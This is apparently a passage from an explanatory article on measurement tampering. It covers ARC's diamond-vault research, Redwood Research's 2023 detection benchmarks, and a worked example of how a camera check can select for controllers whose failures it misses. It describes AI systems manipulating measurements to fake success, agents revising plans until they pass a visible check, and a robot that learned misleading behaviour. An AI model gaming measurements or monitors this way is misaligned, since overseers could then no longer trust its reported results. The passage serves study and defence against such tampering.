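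In follow-up research, ARC studied the inside of the predicting model instead of adding sensors. It aimed to find the normal reason for a good prediction, such as light reflecting from a diamond that has stayed in place, and raise an alarm when the same prediction arises for another reason. In 2022 ARC was still trying to define precisely what counts as such a reason.

### The 2023 benchmarks

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was an early attempt to test detection methods. It defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. The researchers built four text-only datasets.

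One dataset turns the vault into short computer programs. Some programs remove the diamond but still make three measurements indicate that it is there. A model learns to predict the measurements, and the detection method must separate real successes from false ones. The method is given a trusted set of examples, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted set without the correct answers. In the vault dataset, the untrusted set had 20,000 examples, with 40% real successes and 10% false ones.

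The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did worse than a model trained on the correct answers. The researchers wrote the false successes into the data themselves rather than training an AI system to produce them, so the results are weak evidence about today's models or about robots. A laboratory could still divide its data the same way, with thoroughly inspected runs as the trusted set and all other runs as the untrusted set.

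### Equipment not trained against the camera

The argument about selection hardly applies to a machine tool that repeats a fixed program. The tool may fail in ways that the camera misses, but nothing selects for those failures. The camera's miss rate in ordinary testing is therefore a reasonable guide to its miss rate in use, as long as the tests include the causes of failure that affect both the camera and the controller.

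Developers can select for failures that a camera misses even if they never train the robot on the camera's results, for example by using the camera to choose between two control programs. Suppose the camera check passes every success, 5% of visible failures, and all hidden failures. Program A succeeds 90% of the time, and all its failures are visible. Program B succeeds 85% of the time, and half its failures are hidden. The check would pass A about 90.5% of the time and B about 92.9% of the time, so developers who relied on it would choose B, the less reliable program.

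| Program | Real successes | Failures passed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5% | 90.5% |
| B | 85% | 7.9% | 92.9% |

The developers would choose program B, which is worse. If they repeated the comparison with every new version, they would keep favouring programs whose failures the camera can't see. Retrying an action until it passes the camera check has a similar effect.

An AI agent that plans its own actions is a less certain case. It may never have trained with this camera, but if it can see the results of the camera check, it can change its plan until it passes. A general-purpose model may also have learned in earlier training to produce results that graders accept. OpenAI's grasping robot shows that such training can produce misleading behaviour, but not how often a model would carry that behaviour over to a new robot and camera.

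Operators can limit these effects by withholding the external camera's pass/fail results from the agent and by using a different measurement to choose between programs. They should also physically inspect a random sample of the runs the camera passed. With program B, about 8.5% of those runs are really failures, so inspecting 30 of them would reveal at least one failure about 93% of the time.
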